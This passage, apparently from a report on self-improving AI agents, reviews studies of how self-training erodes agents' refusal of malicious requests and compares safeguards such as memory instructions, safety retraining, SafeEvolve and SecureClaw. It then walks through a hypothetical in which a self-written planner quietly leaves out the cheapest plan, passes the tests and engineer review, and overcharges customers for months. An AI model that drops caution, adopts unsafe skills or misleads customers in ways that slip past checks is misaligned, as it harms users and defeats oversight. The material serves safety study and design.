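Shao and colleagues, who documented how self-improvement made agents less cautious, also tried to reverse the effect. Most of their remedies were a sentence or two of extra instructions. For example, they told agents that memories were "for reference only" and that the agents must decide for themselves.

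| Remedy | Measure | Original agent | After self-improvement | With the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat memories as reference material | Malicious coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Treat memories as reference material | Unsafe answers in the cases with user ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Consider safety when choosing among drafts | Malicious coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
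| Retrain the base model for safety | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The instructions about memories and drafts are easy to add, but each recovered only about a quarter of the loss, so they are useful alongside other safeguards but poor substitutes for any of them.

Safety retraining is the only one of these remedies that changes the weights. After a model has trained itself on its own coding problems, engineers train it briefly on examples of safe behaviour. This is meant to restore caution lost in self-training and doesn't fix a faulty tool or memory. In the one model Shao and colleagues tried, it raised the share of safe answers by 3.25 points, but the model was still less safe than at the start. It also used extra computing. *SAHOO* instead builds safety constraints into the objective that guides each improvement, to avoid having to restore caution afterwards.

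A warning worked much better for tools that agents took from the internet. When warned to assess each software project and refuse unsafe ones, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of projects with hidden malicious code, up from 7.28%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5%, up from 2.70%. Nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through. All the samples were malicious, so the test doesn't show how often the warning would make an agent reject harmless projects.

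Shao and colleagues proposed two checks for tools that agents write themselves, but did not test either. A program would scan the code of each new tool for known weaknesses, and a language model would check the tool again whenever the agent reused it for a different task. The second check matters because nearly half of the unsafe cases in their experiments involved a sound tool that the agent used carelessly.

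### Safeguards compared on the same agent

Mao and colleagues tested several safeguards on OpenClaw, an agent that saves skills from past tasks. Their own method, SafeEvolve, has a language model read each new skill and mark unsafe passages. A second step may delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve favours useful, low-risk ones. It also retires skills that have repeatedly led to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks.

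The figures are for harmless tasks in a new session, after the agent had learned from a mixture of malicious and harmless ones.

| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.3% | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 30.7% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based audit | 4.7% | 24.7% | 60.0% |
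| ClawKeeper, with safety skills, plugins and a separate watcher | 7.3% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 11.3% | 52.0% |

Each row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve allowed harm in six and SecureClaw in seven. SecureClaw completed far more of the work. SafeEvolve's main advantage is that the agent retrieved unsafe skills much less often, which could matter if later tasks made those skills more dangerous.

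Retiring suspicious skills accounts for much of the drop in completed tasks. Without that step, SafeEvolve completed 60.7% of the 150 tasks and allowed harm in eight instead of six. A difference of two tasks is too small to justify giving up a fifth of the agent's work, unless the harm is severe.

Each safeguard only slightly reduced the share of malicious tasks the agent carried out, from 70% without a safeguard to between 66% and 69% with one. The safeguards mainly kept past harm from spreading into later work.

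### One planner from proposal to rollback

Suppose the company combines these safeguards after its trouble with planner 4, and the agent then writes planner 5. Planner 5 cancels subscriptions promptly, but when a customer asks for a cheaper plan, it leaves out the cheapest one.

1. The agent writes planner 5 in an isolated copy of its code, where it can't read or change the tests. The company's software records which version it came from.
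2. An outside program checks the signed goals and the agent's permissions. Planner 5 has changed neither, so it passes.
3. The program tests the new version on fresh cases and on 300 old ones, including 50 cancellations. The share of problems solved rises from 78% to 84%, and every cancellation goes through. No test involves a request for a cheaper plan.
4. An engineer reads the code and 20 sample conversations. Such requests make up 1% of messages, so there is only an 18% chance that the sample contains one. Even then, the engineer would have to notice that a plan was missing.
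5. The company installs planner 5 in ten of its 1,000 copies for a week. About 70 customers ask for a cheaper plan and don't hear about the cheapest. Few complain, because they don't know it exists.
6. The company installs planner 5 everywhere.

Three months later, an auditor compares customers' bills with the available plans and finds the fault. The engineers add requests for cheaper plans to the tests and run the tests on every stored version instead of relying on the old scores. Planner 3 passes, but planner 5 fails, as do planners 6 and 7, which the agent had begun to develop from it.

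The company reinstalls planner 3, but the agent's memory now holds three months of conversations in which the agent left out the cheapest plan and the customer ended up satisfied. Planner 3 may start to imitate those conversations, so the engineers have to delete them or restore an older memory, and then test the planner and memory together. If no combination passes, the company has to pause the agent and let people answer the messages.

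By then, planner 5 has handled about 90,000 requests for a cheaper plan. Even after it restores the software, the company has to use its billing records to find the customers who overpaid and refund them.
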